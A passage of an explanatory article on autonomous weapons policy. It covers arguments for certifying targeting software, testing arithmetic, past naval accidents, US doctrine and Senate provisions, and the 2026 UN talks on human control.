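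Cummings thinks a weapon like the Tomahawk already does better against fixed, well-mapped targets than a pilot, who is busy flying the aircraft and avoiding enemy fire. Although she argues for certification, in 2019 she considered human control essential for moving targets because image-recognition software was too unreliable. A bus lying on its side, for example, could confuse it.

The embassy bombing also shows the weak point of the first layer. The target itself was wrong, so a more precise weapon would still have hit the embassy. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, but argues that accountability is clear when a senior person has certified the target.

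The second layer requires a great deal of testing. Suppose crews misidentify 5% of targets and the weapon 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, testers need about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 6,700

trials for the crews and as many for the weapon. If the weapon misidentifies only 1%, about 280 trials each are enough. A large advantage is therefore much easier to certify than a small one, as long as the trials resemble combat. Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to predict when image-recognition software will make a mistake, and that nobody has solved the problem for civilian systems either.

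Of the accidents, Vincennes best supports her position, because the ship's combat system showed the correct altitude but the crew got it wrong. On Gettysburg, however, the identification equipment was faulty. A certificate applies only to equipment that still works as it did in the tests, so it would need to be backed by regular checks in service and a rule that stops the weapon from relying on a failed part.

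Cummings writes that American weapons makers are protected from liability for battlefield accidents, and she wants to end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons. This could reduce the problem of the moral crumple zone, because the company that wrote the software could also be held liable.

### American doctrine and the Senate's provisions

American military doctrine is moving toward less direct human control. The April 2026 revision foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and warns that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This appears in a new chapter on the future, so it is a forecast, not an order to build such weapons.

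The doctrine also says the military must avoid relying too much on AI output "without human oversight", and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. According to NDTV, the text calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The public can't easily check the wording because the latest version available is from 2018.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The first statement would be true of both operators in the arithmetic, although one lets through more than three times as many wrong attacks as the other. It also does not specify which decisions count as critical. A more informative assurance would include how many nominations operators reject and how often investigators later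 find that an approved target was wrong.

The AI company Anthropic, which supplies tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, clashed with the department when it insisted that people should make the final decision to use force and that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would go further than the present directive. It would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang reports that it would also create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could supply some of what accident reports leave out, if crews trust it enough to report their own mistakes.

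The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, although it would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make thorough tests of operators and software together much less likely.

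### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible new instrument. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair said the elements include a requirement for control and human judgment, and also cover accountability and the need to understand a weapon's effects, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

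Hepworth and colleagues quote an earlier version of the phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch had asked the experts to apply the word "human" to both judgment and control. In the phrase diplomats now use, "control and human judgment", "human" modifies only "judgment", which may leave more room for control by software.

Governments already read the requirement differently. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the text does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This reading is reasonable, since a homing missile in flight could not meet such a requirement, but it leaves open which phases do require human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the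 last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The November review conference was supposed to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Antena 3 reports that Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, while American diplomats looked for a compromise.

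The talks ended before dawn on Saturday, November 21. The countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The experts may still recommend making the result a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

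Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus process. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a resolution that called for negotiations. Countries did this in 2008, when they adopted a ban on cluster munitions outside the convention. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind two of the countries investing most heavily in such weapons.
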